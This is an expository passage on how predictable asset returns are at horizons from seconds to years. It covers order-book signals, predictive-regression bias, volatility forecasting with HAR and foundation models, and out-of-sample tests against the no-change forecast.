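An exchange keeps an order book, a list of waiting offers to buy and sell at stated prices. The best of these offers are the bid and the ask, and the point halfway between them is the mid-quote. Suppose 5,000 shares are waiting to be bought at $45.18 and 500 to be sold at $45.19. Purchases of 500 shares would push the ask to $45.20, while it would take sales of 5,000 to push the bid down. The mid-quote's next move is therefore more likely to be up. Recent trades also help predict the next move, because big investors usually split a large order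 into many small ones, so one purchase tends to follow another.

Aït-Sahalia, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *How and When are High-Frequency Stock Returns Predictable?*, measured how well recent trades and quotes predict short-horizon returns. They used every trade and every change in the best bid and ask for the shares in the S&P 100 index over the 505 trading days of 2019 and 2020. From these they calculated 13 quantities, such as the imbalance between purchases and sales, over each of nine past windows that together reach back 25.6 seconds. They fitted a penalised linear regression and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to these 117 predictors. Each day's forecasts came from a model fitted to the previous five days. The target was the average price of trades over the next few seconds, relative to the current mid-quote.

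For the median share, the models explained about 10% of the variance of 5-second returns out of sample, and about 4% for 30-second returns. The benchmark was the average return of the test period, which over five seconds is almost the same as a forecast of no change. R² was above zero for every share, and the models got the direction of the next move right about 64% of the time. The most useful predictors were the imbalance of recent trades, the latest return and the imbalance of the order book, mostly measured over the last tenth of a second. Random forests, boosted trees and neural networks did about as well as the penalised regression, but ordinary least squares overfitted badly.

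The forecasts stop working quickly. For Intel, which Aït-Sahalia and colleagues used as a typical case, R² fell to zero within three to five minutes. Accuracy also depended on having the latest data. When the forecast period started 10 milliseconds after the model's last data, Intel's R² for 5-second returns dropped from 14% to 2.5%, apparently because quotes make most of the predicted move within those 10 milliseconds, far faster than a person can react. Across the whole group of shares, average R² fell from 12% to 2% with a 100-millisecond delay, according to a later supplement by Aït-Sahalia, Fan and colleagues, *Supplemental Material for "How and When are High-Frequency Stock Returns Predictable?"*.

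Most of the forecasts are correct but too small to trade on, because a trader also has to pay the spread. The standard deviation of 5-second returns in these data is 2.3 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). With an R² of 10%, the typical forecast is √0.10 × 2.3, or about 0.7 basis points. Over 30 seconds, the standard deviation is 4.4 basis points and the typical forecast is about 0.9. In a sample of Intel's quotes from January 2019, the bid was $45.18 and the ask $45.19, so buying at the ask and selling at the bid costs 2.2 basis points before fees, about three times the typical 5-second forecast.

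Some of the R² is probably less useful than it looks because of the choice of target. If the next few trades are purchases, they take place at the ask, so their average price is above the mid-quote even if the quotes never move. A model can earn a positive R² by forecasting this, but a trader who acts on the forecast also has to buy at the ask. The effect should be largest for low-priced shares, because the minimum spread of one cent is a larger fraction of their price. The three shares with the highest R² were the three cheapest: Ford (48%, average price $8.10), General Electric (39%, $9.00) and Kinder Morgan (33%, $17.60). Aït-Sahalia and colleagues instead suggest that more orders queue at the best prices of such shares, which makes buying and selling pressure easier to read. They also report that other definitions of the return give similar results.

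The forecasts are worth most to traders who do not pay the spread. A market maker posts a bid and an ask and hopes to earn the difference. In the Intel example, selling at the ask earns 1.1 basis points relative to the mid-quote. If the model forecasts a rise of 1.5 basis points, the market maker expects to lose 0.4 basis points on the sale and should cancel the offer before someone takes it. This requires a faster connection than competitors have, which helps to explain why trading firms spend so much to save milliseconds.

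Results for horizons between a few minutes and a day are more mixed. Aleti, Bollerslev and Siggaard (2025), in *Intraday Market Return Predictability Culled from the Factor Zoo*, found that recent returns on many factor portfolios, which group shares by traits such as size or valuation, help predict the whole market's return within the day. Profits are harder to find. Fred Liu and Lars Stentoft tried 17 methods on US shares and funds from 2004 to 2016. According to LeCompte, in *Robustness and Exploitability of Intraday Stock Return Prediction*, the best combinations had Sharpe ratios of 2.21 for funds and 3.79 for portfolios of shares after costs, but many others lost money. With so many combinations tried, the best would look good partly by luck. Laly (2025), in *High-frequency momentum and contrarian strategies in U.S. blue chips*, tested rules that follow or bet against recent moves,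 and none beat the benchmark after reasonable trading costs.

### About a month: slow-moving predictors

At longer horizons the order book is useless, and forecasters turn to variables that change slowly. The best known is the dividend-price ratio, which is the past year's dividends divided by the current price. When investors demand a higher return for holding shares, they pay less for the same dividends, so a high ratio should come before high returns. This can happen in an efficient market, as in Lucas's economy. The usual model has two equations:

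r(t) = α + β·x(t−1) + u(t)

x(t) = γ + ρ·x(t−1) + e(t)

Here r is the return above the interest rate on safe assets, x is the log of the dividend-price ratio, and ρ measures how slowly the ratio changes. If β is 0.01 in monthly data, a ratio 20% above its normal level raises the forecast for next month by about 0.2 percentage points. By comparison, a share index commonly moves by 4% or 5% in a month.

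Tests on past returns would almost certainly miss such an effect. Suppose x explains 1% of the variance of monthly returns, ρ is 0.98, and the correlation between u and e is −0.95. The slow changes in x contribute about +0.010 to the correlation between one month's return and the next. But a surprise rise in price also lowers the ratio, and with it the forecast for the next month, which contributes about −0.019. The resulting correlation is about −0.009, and a test would need nearly 4,000 years of monthly data for a 50% chance of detecting it.

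Regressing returns on the ratio directly creates the opposite problem, because the ordinary t-test finds predictability too often. It does so because the ratio is close to having a unit root and its shocks are nearly equal and opposite to the shocks to returns. Campbell and Yogo (2006), in *Efficient tests of stock return predictability*, estimated a 95% confidence interval for ρ of 0.957 to 1.007 in quarterly US data from 1926 to 2002. If the price unexpectedly rises by 5%, the return shock u is +5% and the ratio shock e is about −5%.

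These two facts together bias the estimate of β. Least squares underestimates ρ in a persistent series, for the reasons behind the Dickey-Fuller distribution, and the error carries over:

average error in β̂ = [cov(u, e)/var(e)] × average error in ρ̂

With 100 observations and ρ = 0.975, the estimate of ρ is on average at least 0.04 too low. If a 1% rise in price lowers the ratio by 1%, the estimate of β is then too high by about the same amount, even if the ratio has no effect on returns.

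In the extreme case, β is zero, ρ is exactly one, and u is exactly −e. The return is then a constant minus the change in x, so regressing it on x(t−1) gives the Dickey-Fuller regression with a constant, with the sign of the slope reversed. The t-statistic for β is therefore the Dickey-Fuller statistic times minus one. A one-sided 5% test for a positive β rejects when the t-statistic exceeds 1.645, that is, when the Dickey-Fuller statistic is below −1.645. Because x is a random walk, this happens in about 46% of samples, even though x has no predictive value.

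The t-test also rejects too often in less extreme cases. Campbell and Yogo cite simulations by Graham Elliott and James Stock with 100 observations, ρ = 0.975 and a correlation of −0.9, in which a one-sided test at the 10% level rejected a true null about 30% of the time. Campbell and Yogo also calculate that, with a correlation of −0.95, a 5% test rejects more than 7.5% of the time whenever T(ρ − 1) is between about −79 and 8. To fall below that range with 900 months of data, ρ would have to be less than about 0.91, a half-life of seven or eight months. An ADF test can reject a unit root when ρ is well above 0.91, so a rejection does not make the t-test reliable.

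Campbell and Yogo remove part of the noise in the return. If ρ were known, the analyst could calculate the predictor's latest surprise, x(t) − ρ·x(t−1), and subtract the part of the return that goes with it. The estimate of β from the remaining return would be less noisy and no longer biased. Since ρ is unknown, they first use the DF-GLS test to find a range of plausible values, then repeat the calculation across the range and count β as positive only if it is positive throughout. A unit-root test is useful to a forecaster here when applied to the predictor rather than the price.

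Some of the evidence for predictability survives this correction. In data from 1926 to 2002, the ratio of ten-year average earnings to price predicted returns at monthly, quarterly and annual frequencies. The dividend-price ratio did so only in annual data. After 1952 it predicted returns at all three frequencies, but only if ρ is assumed not to be above one, and the data could not rule out a higher value. Short-term interest rates and the gap between long and short rates also predicted returns from 1952 to 2002. The ordinary t-test was valid for these two predictors because their shocks have little correlation with returns.

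These results come from fitting the whole sample, which is easier than forecasting in real time. They also imply little predictability over shorter periods. By Sims's scaling, a slow-moving predictor that explains 1% of the variance of monthly returns explains about 0.05% of the variance of daily returns.

### Why the size of a move is easier to forecast

Suppose a share moves by 0.5% on calm days and 2% on turbulent days, and a coin toss decides whether each move is up or down. Each day has a 95% chance of being the same type as the day before. Because the tosses are independent, returns are uncorrelated and nobody can forecast tomorrow's direction. But after a 2% move, tomorrow's expected squared return is 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 0.25, or 3.81, compared with 0.44 after a 0.5% move. Squared returns have an autocorrelation of 0.90, so today's squared return explains 81% of the variance of tomorrow's.

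The price in this example is a martingale, so the forecast of tomorrow's price is still today's price. Competition does not remove the pattern in the size of price moves. Traders who expect a rise buy now, which brings the rise forward, but traders who expect a large move in an unknown direction have no reason to buy or sell the share. They could buy options, which pay off when prices move a lot, but that mainly raises the price of options.

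Volatility is harder to measure in real markets, because a price can swing widely during the day and still end near where it began. If the daily returns in the example followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5% or 2%, the autocorrelation of squared returns would fall from 0.90 to 0.16, although volatility itself would be just as persistent. Forecasters therefore add up the day's squared five-minute returns to get the realised variance, whose square root is the realised volatility. With 78 five-minute returns in a trading day, the autocorrelation of realised variance in the example would be 0.85.

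Brini (2026), in *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, gives the corresponding figures for real assets. Across 40 US shares from 2015 to early 2026, the average autocorrelation of daily realised variance was 0.60, so one day's value alone explained about 36% of the variance of the next day's. The daily return on the S&P 500 fund explained well under 1% of the variance of the next day's return. The autocorrelation of realised variance was 0.78 for S&P 500 futures and zero for gold. The gold figure is probably due to a few extreme days, which dominate any calculation with squared returns. This is one reason to model the logarithm of volatility instead.

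The standard simple model, the heterogeneous autoregressive model (HAR), forecasts tomorrow's volatility from three averages:

forecast = b₀ + b₁·(today) + b₂·(average of the last 5 days) + b₃·(average of the last 22 days)

With illustrative coefficients of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, a share whose volatility was 3% today, 2% over the week and 1.5% over the month has a volatility forecast of 2.2%. If returns were normally distributed, the 95% range around the no-change price forecast would be about ±4.3%, compared with ±2.9% using the monthly average.

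Brini compared eight models of this older kind with nine foundation models on 50 shares, currencies and futures. Foundation models are neural networks trained on large collections of series from many fields, such as weather and energy use. Brini gave them 1,000 days of each asset's volatility (512 for one of them) and no further training. The error measure, QLIKE, penalises forecasts that are too low more than forecasts that are too high. The loss is 0.31 if the actual variance is twice the forecast and 0.19 if it is half. The table gives each model's average loss relative to a HAR model in logarithms (Log-HAR), so a figure below one is better than Log-HAR.

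| Model | 1 day ahead | 5 days ahead | 22 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 0.999 | 1.008 | 1.068 |
| Tiny Time Mixers (pretrained) | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.988 |
| TimesFM 2.5 (pretrained) | 0.997 | 1.060 | 1.149 |
| Sundial (pretrained) | 0.999 | 1.087 | 1.183 |
| Chronos-Bolt, larger version (pretrained) | 1.065 | 1.088 | 1.180 |
| Lag-Llama (pretrained) | 1.535 | 1.588 | 1.024 |

Only Tiny Time Mixers, the smallest of the nine, beat Log-HAR at all three horizons, by 1% to 2%. At one and five days, its advantage disappeared when Brini corrected every model for forecasting too low on average. An investor who used it to keep a portfolio's volatility constant would have gained a few basis points a year before trading costs. Some of the pretrained models may have seen data from the test period during training, which would make their results look better, but most still lost to Log-HAR. Averaging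 the forecasts of Tiny Time Mixers and Log-HAR worked as well as the better of the two, because the two models make different errors.

Machine-learning models that users train on volatility data do not clearly beat econometric models. Kılıç (2026), in *Linear and Nonlinear Econometric Models versus Machine-Learning Models*, compared boosted trees and several neural networks with five econometric models on the S&P 500 and 40 US shares. The machine-learning models sometimes beat the basic HAR model, but they did not consistently beat the best econometric model. One day ahead, the best was a HAR model that switches between hidden calm and turbulent states. A month ahead, it was usually a long-memory model, in which the effect of a shock fades very slowly. However, Brini's long-memory model did about 10% worse than Log-HAR at that horizon, even though both studies used shares from the same database.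 The evidence that simple models are hard to beat is therefore stronger than the evidence that any particular one is best.

Whether one forecasts volatility at all matters much more than which volatility model one uses. Brini suggests that pretrained models may suit volatility better than returns because volatility is persistent and mean-reverting, like many of the series in their training data, while daily returns are close to noise. Such models showed no incremental skill on real returns in the preregistered evaluation *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (2026).

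### Why known patterns fade

Suppose traders discover that a share tends to rise by 0.5% every Friday. Some of them buy on Thursday, which moves part of the rise to Thursday, and others then buy on Wednesday to get ahead of them. The buying stops when the remaining gain no longer covers the cost of trading. Allan Timmermann and Clive Granger argued in 2004 that stable forecasting patterns in prices are unlikely to last, because they disappear once enough investors find them. The autocorrelation in weekly share returns has weakened, which fits this argument, though cheaper and faster trading could have weakened it without anyone exploiting the pattern.

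In 2016, David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 variables that academic studies had used to predict which shares would do better than others, and tracked the profits of portfolios built on each one. Profits were 26% lower than in the original data during the period between the end of that data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. A portfolio that originally earned 0.60% a month would have earned about 0.44% and then 0.25%. Most investors could not have known about the pattern before publication, so the first drop mostly reflects the original researchers' luck and their search through many variables. McLean and Pontiff attributed the further drop to investors who read the research and traded on it.

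Patterns last longer when something stops traders from exploiting them. Aït-Sahalia and colleagues expect predictability over seconds to persist because exploiting it takes expensive technology that few firms have, while any fund manager can trade on patterns at longer horizons. The link between dividend-price ratios and later returns could also last if it reflects a reward for bearing risk, since investors would then not want to trade it away.

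Using a pattern after it has disappeared makes forecasts worse by as much as the pattern once improved them. If returns have an autocorrelation of 0.1, a forecast based on the last return has 1% lower error variance than one that ignores it. If the true autocorrelation falls to zero, the same forecast has 1% higher error variance. Refitting the model on recent data limits the damage, but with only 250 days of data, the autocorrelation must exceed about 0.06 in absolute value (the 1/√T threshold for a lagged return) for the refitted forecast to do better than ignoring the last return.

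## Whether forecasting models beat the no-change forecast

A pattern in past returns may be due to chance, or it may have faded since traders found it. The direct test is to forecast returns that were not used to build the model and compare the errors with those of the no-change forecast. If the model's errors are reliably smaller, its forecasts contain usable information, whatever the result of a unit-root test on the price.

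### Exchange rates since 1983

Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff made this comparison famous in 1983. They tested the models economists then used, which explained exchange rates with countries' money supplies, incomes and interest rates. None reliably beat the no-change forecast 1 to 12 months ahead, even though Meese and Rogoff gave the models the actual future values of the explanatory variables, which a forecaster would not have known. Baquero and Menezes (2026), in *Bitcoin's Power Law*, count the result among the most replicated negative findings in empirical macroeconomics.

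Later researchers found models that beat the no-change forecast, but these results are fragile. Barbara Rossi concluded in her 2013 survey of exchange-rate forecasting that predictability depends on the predictor, the horizon, the sample period and the method of evaluation. Linear models with few coefficients did best, and the hardest benchmark to beat was a random walk without drift.

Results are similar in newer markets. Baquero and Menezes cite a 2024 study by Puoti and colleagues in which the no-change forecast matched or beat 14 statistical and machine-learning models at forecasting Bitcoin and four other cryptocurrencies 1, 7 and 30 days ahead. They also cite a 2023 study by Gradojevic and colleagues in which random forests beat a random walk for daily Bitcoin returns but not for hourly ones.

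### Measuring errors against no change

Let y be the return over the forecast period and f the forecast of it. The no-change forecast is f = 0, so its error is simply y. The error ratio compares the two sets of absolute errors:

error ratio = Σ|y − f| / Σ|y|

A ratio below one means the model beat the no-change forecast. Suppose the returns are +1%, −2% and +1%, and the model forecasts +0.5% each time. Its absolute errors add up to 3.5 and those of the no-change forecast to 4, so the ratio is 0.875. If the model had forecast +2% each time, it would have gotten the same directions right, but its errors would have added up to 6 and the ratio would have been 1.5.

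With squared errors, one minus the ratio is the out-of-sample R². It can be negative, unlike the R² of a regression on the data used to fit it. If returns and forecasts are normally distributed, a forecast that explains a share R² of the variance has a ratio of mean absolute errors of √(1 − R²), so an R² of 1% gives a ratio of 0.995. Forecasts unrelated to the returns, with a standard deviation k times that of the returns, have a ratio of √(1 + k²), which is 1.02 for k = 0.2.

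### The Diebold-Mariano test

A ratio slightly below one may be luck. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed a test for this in 1995. For each forecast, the analyst calculates how much smaller the model's error is than the no-change error:

d(t) = |y(t)| − |y(t) − f(t)|

The test statistic is the average of d divided by its standard error:

DM = d̄ / √(ω²/n)

where n is the number of forecasts and ω² is the long-run variance of d. The long-run variance matters when forecast periods overlap. Two 20-day forecasts made on consecutive days share 19 days of returns, so their errors are strongly correlated. David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold added a correction for small samples, which shrinks the statistic by about 10% for 200 forecasts made 20 days ahead.

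Suppose a share moves by 0.8% on an average day, so the no-change forecast has an average absolute error of 0.8 percentage points, and a model's average absolute error over 250 days is 0.78 points. If d, the daily difference between the two absolute errors, has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, its average has a standard error of 0.0126 points and the test statistic is 1.58, just short of the one-sided 5% cut-off of 1.645. Yet the ratio of the two average errors, 0.975, implies an R² of about 5%, which would be large for daily returns.

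For squared errors, the expected test statistic for a correct forecast is about ½·√(n·R²), where n is the number of separate forecasts. An analyst therefore needs about 1,080 forecasts for an even chance of detecting an R² of 1%. A test of the correlation between forecasts and returns would need only a quarter as many, because it has no penalty for the size of the forecast.

The normal critical values also assume that neither forecast is a special case of the other. But most models reduce to the no-change forecast when every coefficient is zero. If the true coefficients are zero, the estimated ones only add noise, so the model does worse than no change on average and the test rejects less than 5% of the time. Todd Clark and Michael McCracken worked out critical values for such cases in 2001.

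### Correcting for many models

Trying many models makes a lucky result likely, as does testing many prices. Suppose ten unrelated models produce worthless forecasts with a standard deviation one-tenth that of daily returns. Over 250 days, each model has about a 21% chance of beating the no-change forecast on total squared error, and there is about a 91% chance that at least one will.

Peter Hansen's test for superior predictive ability (2005) accounts for the analyst's search across many models. (He is not the Hansen who proposed averaging models in levels and differences.) The analyst calculates a statistic like Diebold and Mariano's for every model and keeps the largest, or zero if every model loses to the benchmark. The analyst then repeatedly resamples whole trading days with replacement, adjusts the average differences so that no model has an advantage, and records the largest statistic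 each time. The p-value is the share of these simulated maximums at least as large as the one from the actual data. Very poor models could make the test too cautious, so Hansen's adjustment largely removes their influence.

### Pretrained models on stock index futures

Rishabh Upadhyay applied these tools to foundation models in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* The five main models were Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5, Moirai 2.0 and TiRex, which have between 11 million and 205 million parameters. Each model received the last 400 minutes of data on Nasdaq-100 or S&P 500 futures and forecast the return over the next 5, 30, 60 or 120 minutes, with no training on these markets.

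Upadhyay tested five models on four forms of the data: prices, log returns, log returns divided by recent volatility, and returns over periods of equal trading volume instead of equal time. With four horizons and two markets, this made 160 comparisons. To pass, a forecast needed an error ratio of 0.995 or less and a 95% confidence interval entirely below one.

None of the 160 comparisons passed in the main test period, which ran from January 2025 to April 2026 for the S&P and to May 2026 for the Nasdaq. Every ratio and every confidence interval was above one. Hansen's test covered the 60 comparisons per market that used transformed data, and gave a p-value of 1.000 for both markets.

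| Data given to the model | Lowest and highest error ratio |
|---|---|
| Prices | 1.019 to 1.145 |
| Log returns, with or without volatility scaling | 1.007 to 2.07 |
| Returns over equal trading volume | 1.07 to 139 |

The worst figures in the last row come from models forecasting hundreds of steps ahead, far beyond their normal range, so they are not evidence that trading volume contains no information. The best ratio was 1.007, for Chronos-2's forecast of 5-minute S&P returns from log returns. Upadhyay then scored the first three forms of data on 39 days in September and October 2026. The models did not beat the no-change forecast in any of those 120 comparisons either, and the ratios ranged from 1.011 to 2.04.

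Upadhyay preregistered the study in a limited sense, fixing the plan in a time-logged local file rather than an outside registry, and opened the main test data once. The software had already printed the mean and standard deviation of the test returns, but no forecasts. The later sample existed before the plan did, so it is a retrospective check. Some models may have trained on data from part of the main period, which should have helped them. This cannot have happened in the later sample.

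Most of the errors came from forecasts that were too large. In the development data, Upadhyay rescaled the return-based forecasts by the factor that best fitted the outcomes. Even then, the best ratios were between 0.9965 and 1.002, and the rescaled forecasts held almost no information about direction. The models also forecast moves of about the same size when random signs replaced the real signs of the returns.

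Kronos, a model trained on more than 12 billion records of financial prices, did worse than the general models. Its forecasts varied about 1.5 times as much as actual returns, and its error ratio in the Nasdaq development data was 1.72. Forecasts that varied that much but were unrelated to returns would have a ratio of about 1.80 if returns were normally distributed. Training Kronos from scratch on Nasdaq data lowered the ratio to 1.10, while fine-tuning the released version raised it to 1.99.

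Kronos looked better on daily returns. In the main test period, the rank correlation between its forecasts and the next day's Nasdaq return was 0.116 (p = 0.015), close to the 0.133 in the development data. But trading one small futures contract in the forecast direction earned $4,682 over 349 sessions, while holding the contract earned $13,587. In the later sample, the Nasdaq correlation was −0.008. The S&P result for the later sample passed, with a correlation of 0.228 and a profit above both benchmarks. Upadhyay does not claim it as a success because it was one of four results examined after the main test had failed.

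### A volatility gain from a simple average

One of the planned tests did succeed. When Moirai received volatility-scaled returns, its 5-minute volatility forecasts had a lower loss than the HAR model's, by 2.9% for the Nasdaq and 1.9% for the S&P. To scale the returns, however, Upadhyay had already used a volatility forecast, an exponentially weighted moving average of squared returns:

new variance = 0.95 × old variance + 0.05 × latest squared return

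This average alone beat HAR by 4.5% and 3.2%. Moirai's loss was higher than the average's by 1.6% for the Nasdaq and 1.4% for the S&P, and both differences were statistically significant. The gain over HAR therefore came from the average, which was part of Moirai's input, rather than from Moirai itself. No model beat HAR at horizons of 30 minutes or longer, or at any horizon in the later sample.

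### What the study could have detected

A negative result means little if the method would have missed a real pattern, so Upadhyay tested the method on data with a known pattern. Each one-minute return kept its real size, but its sign came from a simulated process that repeated the previous sign with a fixed probability. When that probability is 80%, the expected sign k minutes ahead is 0.6^k times the present one. These terms sum to at most 1.5, so the predictable part of a move never exceeds about one and a half typical one-minute moves, while the noise keeps growing with the horizon. If all one-minute moves were the same size, the best possible forecast would explain about 15% of the variance over 5 minutes but only 2% over 30 minutes.

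| Forecast of the planted signal (80% repetition) | Error ratio, 5 minutes | Error ratio, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.914 to 0.927 | 0.988 to 0.990 |
| Chronos-2 and TiRex | 0.969 to 0.982 | 1.07 to 1.12 |

The pretrained models recovered roughly a third to a half of the available improvement at 5 minutes, but did worse than the no-change forecast at 30 minutes. A ridge regression (a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients) detected the 5-minute signal in all 11 repetitions for each market. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the pretrained models, because Upadhyay fitted the regression to data from the same artificial process.

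When the sign of the move repeated 60% of the time or less, even the best possible forecast rarely passed the detection test with 2,000 observations. If moves are equal in size, a 60% repeat rate corresponds to an R² of about 0.9% over 5 minutes. A real pattern as weak as the daily reversal that Portnaya found in the S&P 500 fund, with an R² of about 0.65%, could therefore go undetected in a test of this size.

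The study's data are also too noisy to rule out a profitable strategy, though they provide no evidence of one. Upadhyay calculated the profit from trading in the direction of each forecast. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval was above zero about as often as expected by chance. The upper end was above the cost of trading in 60% of the Nasdaq comparisons and 29% of the S&P ones.

### Scores that reward forecasts without skill

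The same failed forecasts looked excellent on another common measure, the correlation between forecast and actual price levels, which was at least 0.9996 for every model and horizon. For 30-minute Nasdaq forecasts, the no-change forecast had a correlation of 0.99991, at least as high as any model's.

The correlation is high because every forecast starts from the present price. Suppose price levels vary over the sample with a standard deviation of 15%, and 30-minute moves have a standard deviation of 0.2%. The correlation between the present price and the price 30 minutes later is then about

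1 − ½·(0.2/15)² = 0.99991

A model that always predicted the exact opposite of the next move would still score about 0.9996. A chart in which the forecast line closely follows the price line is uninformative for the same reason.

Rank correlations within a day can mislead in a less obvious way. Kronos made 12 forecasts of 30-minute returns each day. Upadhyay calculated the rank correlation between each day's forecasts and the returns that followed, then averaged the daily results. Kronos scored 0.188, which would be impressive if it reflected real skill. But a rule that always forecasts a move back to the average price of the last 400 minutes scored 0.348, and when Upadhyay pooled all the days, both scores were slightly negative.

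The simplest case shows why. Suppose the price is a pure random walk whose steps have variance σ², and a rule forecasts a lower return when the price is higher, so that its forecast is x(t) = −P(t). It makes two forecasts, at times 1 and 2, and the outcomes are the next two steps, e(2) and e(3). For two observations, the covariance within the day is

¼·(x(1) − x(2))·(y(1) − y(2))

The forecasts differ by P(2) − P(1), which is e(2), and the outcomes differ by e(2) − e(3), so the covariance is ¼·e(2)·(e(2) − e(3)). Because e(2) and e(3) are independent with mean zero, the expected covariance is σ²/4, even though the rule cannot predict anything.

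In other words, if the price rises between the two forecasts, the second forecast is lower than the first. The first forecast then looks high relative to the day's average, and a rise did follow it. But the forecaster could not have known at time 1 that the forecast would turn out to be the higher of the two. With n forecasts a day, every pair contributes σ² in the same way. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs and the covariance divides their sum by n², so the expected covariance is

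σ²·(n − 1)/(2n)

or 0.46σ² for 12 forecasts. The small-sample bias in the Dickey-Fuller regression with a constant has the same origin.

Upadhyay checked the size of the effect by giving every real one-minute Nasdaq return a random sign. The rule then scored 0.331 on average, about 95% of its score on the real data. Kronos's forecasts had a correlation of 0.857 with the rule's, which probably explains most of Kronos's apparent skill. Pooling forecasts across days, or ranking different assets at the same moment, avoids the problem. Kronos's developers used a different rank score, which averages zero on a random walk. That score is undefined for a no-change forecast, so it cannot show whether a model beats one.

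### Five stocks, 19 instruments and Bitcoin

In other tests, pretrained models showed at most small gains over the no-change forecast. Upadhyay cites Konat and Sarwas (2026), who found that four pretrained models did not outperform the random walk on 19 bond and currency instruments.

*Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (Noguer i Alonso and Franklin, 2026) tests six pretrained models and five neural networks trained on each stock separately. The models forecast the daily returns of Apple, Amazon, Google, JPMorgan and Meta over the next 20 business days, in ten periods between August 2024 and February 2026. A pretrained model had the lowest error in 8 of 10 tasks, but for Apple, JPMorgan and Meta, the model reported as best had a larger error than the no-change forecast. The improvement was significant on the Diebold-Mariano test in only two of the ten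 cases in the paper's table, Chronos on Amazon and Moirai on Google, each with p = 0.042. Neither would pass the Bonferroni threshold for ten tests, which is 0.005.

Even these two gains are doubtful. Moirai's error on Google was 23% smaller than the no-change forecast's, which would mean an R² of about 40% if returns were normal. Noguer i Alonso and Franklin put the usual ceiling for daily returns below 1%. Their Apple figures are also inconsistent. TimesFM has a lower error than Chronos (0.0104 against 0.0121), yet TimesFM loses to no change and Chronos narrowly beats it. This is possible only if the no-change forecast had a different error in the two comparisons, for example because the models forecast different days. The count of wins and the ranking behind it are therefore unreliable.

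Baquero and Menezes compared the no-change forecast with models of Bitcoin's long-run growth. The best known of these is a power law, in which the price is proportional to the number of days since January 2009 raised to a power of about 5.6. They fitted each model on 1 January of each year from 2014 to 2024 and forecast up to 24 months ahead. The table gives root-mean-square errors in the base-10 logarithm of the price, so 0.087 means that the forecast was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2.

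| Months ahead | No change | Random walk with drift | Power law | p-value, no change against power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.367 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.172 | 0.253 | 0.335 | 0.011 |
| 6 | 0.265 | 0.386 | 0.298 | 0.72 |
| 12 | 0.510 | 0.737 | 0.375 | 0.20 |
| 24 | 0.675 | 1.162 | 0.349 | 0.08 |

The no-change forecast was clearly best at one and three months. Adding a drift made the forecast worse at every horizon, because Bitcoin's early growth was too fast to last. The power law had the smallest error at horizons of 12 months or more. Its advantage over the random walk with drift was significant, but its advantage over no change was not. The comparison used only 11 starting dates, and their forecast periods overlapped. Researchers proposed the power law after seeing that Bitcoin's price had roughly followed one, so the early forecasts were not a completely fair test.

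A sum of three S-shaped growth curves fitted the full history best, but its error at 24 months was more than twice the power law's. A ninth-degree polynomial also fitted the past well and had an error of 6,773 at 24 months.

### Ranking stocks against each other

A forecaster choosing among thousands of stocks does not need accurate forecasts of each return, as long as their order is roughly right. For example, a model might forecast returns of 3% for share A and 2% for share B tomorrow, when their true expected returns are 0.1% and −0.1%. The forecasts are far too large and would have a very negative R², but a trader who puts half the money into buying A and half into shorting B still has an expected return of 0.1%.

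Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, measured both kinds of performance for US stocks from 2001 to 2023. Each model forecast the next day's return above the interest rate. R² compares this forecast with a forecast of zero. The trading figures exclude trading costs and are for a portfolio that each day buys the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and shorts the tenth with the lowest. The table shows results for models given the previous 512 days of returns.

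| Model | R² | Correct direction | Yearly return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (boosted decision trees) | −0.03% | 51.2% | 47.0% | 6.39 |
| Chronos, trained from scratch on US returns | −0.59% | 51.4% | 36.8% | 5.42 |
| Chronos, as released | −1.37% | 51.0% | 20.2% | 2.92 |
| Chronos, fine-tuned on US returns | −1.89% | 50.3% | −0.9% | −0.32 |
| TimesFM 2, as released | −2.80% | 49.8% | −1.5% | −0.18 |

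None of the models beat a forecast of zero on squared error, but three of them ranked stocks well enough to produce very high returns on paper. Toto, another pretrained model, had a Sharpe ratio of 6.10 with an R² of −111%. The results depend heavily on the set-up. With only five days of past returns, the released Chronos model lost 31% a year because it forecast that recent moves would continue, but daily returns tended to reverse. Pretraining on financial data worked better than fine-tuning a general model. The best version, a small TimesFM model trained on 1.7 billion observations, had a Sharpe ratio of 7.62, though its R² was about −1.3%.

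Trading costs would remove most or all of these returns. A return of 47% a year is about 0.19% a day, and the portfolio trades every day. In Rahimikia and colleagues' cost tests, some strategies stayed profitable at a cost of 0.2%, but all lost money at 0.4%. The returns also came almost entirely from small companies, whose shares are the most expensive to trade. CatBoost's portfolio earned 126% a year among the smallest quarter of companies and 1.4% among the largest quarter. Some of the small-company return may also be bid-ask bounce, which a trader who pays the spread cannot earn.

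These results are consistent with the failures on index futures. Ranking compares thousands of stocks on the same day, and the errors in individual forecasts largely average out across the portfolio, whereas a forecaster of a single index has only one outcome per period.

### Whether significance tests favour no change

Requiring a model to beat the no-change forecast at the 5% significance level favours the benchmark. Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, argue that this is often a mistake for someone who wants the best forecast. Comparing errors on held-out data already penalises needless complexity, because an overfitted model forecasts badly. They note that choosing a model by the AIC is equivalent in large samples to a significance test at about the 16% level. Adding a 5% test to the held-out comparison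 keeps the simpler model in many cases where the more complex one would have forecast better.

They checked this with simulations. In their main design, the data came from a model with one autoregressive and one moving-average term, and the forecaster chose between that model and a purely autoregressive one. With 50 observations, adding a carefully calibrated Diebold-Mariano test improved forecasts when the simpler model was true or nearly true. With 100 observations, choosing the model with the smaller held-out error gave better forecasts over most of the range. A published version, *On using predictive-ability tests in the selection of time-series prediction models* (Costantini and Kunst, 2020), reaches the same overall conclusion but also reports some gains from testing in small samples.

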